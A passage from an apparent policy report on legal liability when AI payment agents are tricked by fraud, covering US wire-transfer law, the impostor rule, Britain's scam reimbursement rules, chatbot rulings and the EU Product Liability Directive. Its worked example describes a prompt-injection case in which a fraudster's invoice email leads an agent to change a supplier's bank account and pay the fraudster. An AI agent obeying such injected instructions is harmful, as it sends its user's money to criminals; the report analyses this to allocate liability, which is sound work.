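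The appeals court applied the impostor rule, which puts the loss on the party better able to avoid the fraud. The law firm AGG's commentary *Business Email Compromise Fraud* reports that each dealer had evidence that the other was at fault, so the court overturned the judgment the seller had won without a trial.

Other courts have had less trouble deciding who bears the loss. Proskauer's *California court holds defendants liable for fraudulent wire transfer* describes a case in which an impostor diverted a $475,000 legal settlement. The court found that the defendants had been best placed to prevent the fraud and that the plaintiff was not at fault, and an appeals court upheld the full award. However, the law firm Reminger reports that an Ohio appeals court thought it "not a foregone conclusion" that the state should adopt the rule that the party best placed to prevent the fraud bears the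 loss.

### Reimbursement in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to repay many customers whom fraudsters deceive into authorising a payment, normally within five business days (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP scams reimbursement requirement*, 2025). The firm that received the money then contributes half of the repayment.

The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities. A firm doesn't have to repay more than £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse customers who are committing fraud or who were grossly negligent, which means showing a "significant degree of carelessness". The firm has to prove the negligence, and it can't use the negligence exception or the deduction against a customer whose circumstances made them especially vulnerable to the scam. The rules don't cover payments abroad or disputes with a genuine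 supplier over poor goods.

In the policy's first 18 months, firms reimbursed £316 million, or 88% of the money lost, and rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The 88% excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. With those claims included, the share of losses reimbursed rose from 54% before the policy to 65% in its first year, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

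### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

These rules protect different people, but a 1970 argument by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi explains much of them. He argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one. The commentary on Article 4A uses similar reasoning to make banks responsible for offering reasonable security procedures, since banks usually choose the procedures and can best judge how well they work.

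The same reasoning supports the result in Studco's case. The credit union's software produced hundreds to thousands of mismatch warnings a day, some for nothing more than a missing initial. Reviewing 1,000 warnings at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of staff time a day, whereas Studco could have phoned its supplier once.

But the cheapest precaution can change. Britain's Confirmation of Payee service lets payers check, before paying, whether the name they entered matches the name on the account. Software that ignored missing initials but stopped a payment meant for a steel company from reaching a private person's account might well cost less than having every business phone every supplier. The American rule gives a receiving bank little reason to buy such software, and may even discourage it from reading the software's warnings, since the bank becomes liable only once it knows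 about the mismatch.

The usual objection is that people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. The British regulator allows the £100 deduction for this reason. Preventing a fraud also often requires care from two parties, as it would have in the sale of the Ford Explorers. A rule that puts the whole loss on one party gives the other no financial reason to be careful.

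Frontier Economics looked for moral hazard and found no evidence that customers had become less careful. This offers limited reassurance, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, and protection can't make people less careful if they haven't heard of it. The evaluation also covers only the policy's first year.

The evidence that firms responded is better. The value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Rates of incoming fraud fell by 52% to 94% at the five firms where they had been highest before the policy, and by at most 23% at the five where they had been lowest. One would expect this pattern if the new costs caused the change. But unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own, and every firm came under the rules at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

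Some fraud may have moved to payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, yearly scam losses rose from £21 million to £60 million on payments abroad, and from about £59 million to £153 million on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Together these increases are larger than the £73 million fall. However, some of the cryptocurrency payments are also in the main figures, and those scams were already growing before the policy. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026.

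Moral hazard with AI agents arises among the people who build and deploy them. The model itself won't read an email less carefully because its user has insurance. But a deployer who knew that the developer would cover every loss would have less reason to set a payment limit, and a developer who never had to pay for losses would have less reason to train the model against fraud.

### Rulings on AI that made a mistake

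Courts have mostly rejected attempts to treat an AI system as a separate party that can take the blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that bereaved travellers could claim a discount after their flight. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision.

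In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Schneier notes that the ruling may not stand, but supports its reasoning. He argues that if companies could blame faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace human staff with AI, since they have to pay for their staff's mistakes.

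A vendor can also face a claim over a product that another company uses. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The article also describes AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under it, a company that is sued over an AI system it built, altered or used can't defend itself by blaming the harm on the AI.

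In all these disputes, the AI system or the company behind it was accused of an error that no outsider had caused. Deception by a third party adds two difficulties. The fraudster is more to blame than anyone else but usually can't be found, and the victim is often the business or person the agent was working for, whereas Moffatt was a customer of the company that ran the chatbot.

PYMNTS mentions no ruling on an agent that a third party deceived. There may have been one, but the best-known AI rulings leave open who bears the loss in such a case. *Moffatt* decided what Air Canada owed a customer, so it doesn't establish that a deployer must always bear the loss when someone tricks its agent. Air Canada also had no reason to ask the tribunal whether the chatbot's developer should share the cost.

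*Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that agents are tools, and that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Hennis concludes that liability follows the instruction. Ferguson's conference remarks have no legal force.

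The principle that liability follows the instruction works well when a manager tells an agent to do something harmful, but not for prompt injection, where two people have instructed the agent. Suppose a business tells its agent to pay the business's invoices, and a fraudster tells the agent to pay a particular account. If liability follows the harmful instruction, the fraudster is liable but has vanished. If it follows the general instruction, the business is liable, even if a better-made agent would have noticed the fraud.

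The SAFE AI Act, an American bill still in discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). From that description, it would help third parties harmed by an agent more clearly than it would help the agent's own user.

### What the law means by a defect

People who call persuadability a design defect usually mean that someone could have built the agent better. In law, "defect" has a narrower meaning and larger consequences, since in many places manufacturers have to pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless.

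The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends this kind of liability to software, including AI systems, and treats their developers as manufacturers. Hennis reports that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A deployer that extensively rebuilt an agent could therefore take on the developer's liability.

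Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to its safety. A product doesn't become defective merely because a better one comes out later. A manufacturer owes just as much if a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the directive's preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness.

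Under this test, a court could reasonably expect an agent sold for handling email to withstand ordinary phishing emails, because the seller can foresee that it will receive them. The test doesn't require an agent to be impossible to deceive, and if every model sometimes fails, a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect one that never does. Under the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that an agent is "not hardened" against prompt injection would not be a complete defence.

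American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. It might be enough for a claimant to show that ordinary software could have compared the account number with the company's records before the agent paid. The claimant wouldn't need to show that the developer could have built a model that could never be deceived.

According to PYMNTS, Florida's attorney general has already used a product liability theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that precautions considered reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles on firmer standards.

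### An agent that pays a false invoice

Suppose the company in the earlier example of the $8,400 invoice with the changed bank account has removed the checks. Its agent reads the email, updates the supplier's account number and pays the fraudster. The company built the agent on another firm's model, so it is both the deployer and the victim. The table shows how each rule would probably apply, though none was written with this case in mind.

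| Rule or proposal | Probable result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2007 order on telephone records, if a regulator copied it for agents | Whoever has to protect the agent must show that its precautions were reasonable | The order covers only communications companies, and a fine would not repay the loss |
| Article 4A, against the company's own bank | The company bears the loss | The bank let through payments wildly unlike the company's usual ones |
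| Article 4A, against the bank that received the money | The company bears the loss | Someone at that bank knew the name and number didn't match |
| The impostor rule | The company still owes the supplier $8,400 | The fraudster used the supplier's own hacked email |
| British reimbursement | A very small business might get most of the money back | The payment may not count as one the customer was deceived into authorising |
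| *Moffatt* | The company can't tell the supplier that the agent alone was responsible | The case does not cover claims against the developer |
| The German ruling | A developer could not rely only on the argument that the company should have checked | The case was about statements that Google published |
| Ferguson's remarks | The company answers for telling the agent to pay invoices | A court might see the fraudster's instruction as the one that matters |
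| The draft SAFE AI Act | The developer pays, if the company counts as a third party | Congress has not passed it |
| The EU directive | The company gets nothing | The agent also damaged an individual's property or personal data |

A court could find the agent defective and the company would still recover nothing under the EU directive. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover money that a business sends to a fraudster. The company would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on national law, such as a negligence claim.

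Under Article 4A, the company could argue that the payment was unauthorised because it had authorised the agent to pay only real invoices. That argument would probably fail, because the order came through the company's own login and the agent passed whatever security procedure the company and the bank had agreed on. Studco's staff also meant to pay only their real supplier. *Experi-Metal* would help only if the bank had failed to deal fairly, and one payment of $8,400 is very different from the 90 payments and $5 million overdraft in that case.

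The sale of the Ford Explorers suggests the company might do better against its supplier. If the fraudster wrote from the supplier's real mailbox, and the supplier already knew someone had broken into it, a court could decide that the supplier was better able to prevent the fraud. If the email came from a lookalike address, the company's decision to remove the phone call would count heavily against it.

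In Britain, the result could depend on whether a person approved the payment. Suppose the payer is a very small business and the invoice is for £8,400. If the owner believes the invoice and approves the agent's proposed payment, the owner has been deceived into authorising it, which the rules require for reimbursement. The business's bank could deduct £100 and repay £8,300, then recover £4,150 from the bank that received the money.

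If the agent pays without asking, the fraudster has deceived the agent, and the owner may not know about the payment. The owner authorised only the general payment of bills, and nobody lied to get that permission. One could argue that the agent's belief should count as the owner's, since the agent was acting on the owner's behalf. The rules cover payments that customers start through another company's payment service, which makes that reading more plausible but doesn't settle the question. It would be strange if an owner who approved a suspicious payment had better protection than one who never saw it.

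American consumers face a similar problem under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits their losses from unauthorised transfers. A transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. A bank could argue that a consumer who connects an agent to their account has given it the means of access. The consumer could reply that software is not a person, or that the fraudster, not the agent, made the transfer.

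Companies could answer these questions in advance in their terms for agent payments. Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2026 to build agents that make purchases for people, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user doesn't want. For fraud, the terms would need to state whether a payment counts as the customer's own if someone tricked the agent into making it, and whether it matters if the customer had turned off the approval step.

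Frankfurt Kurnit says that even a clear agreement between a business and its vendor doesn't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent. The user's permission also has limits. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed, even though the account holders had asked the agent to do so. The case has gone to an appeals court.
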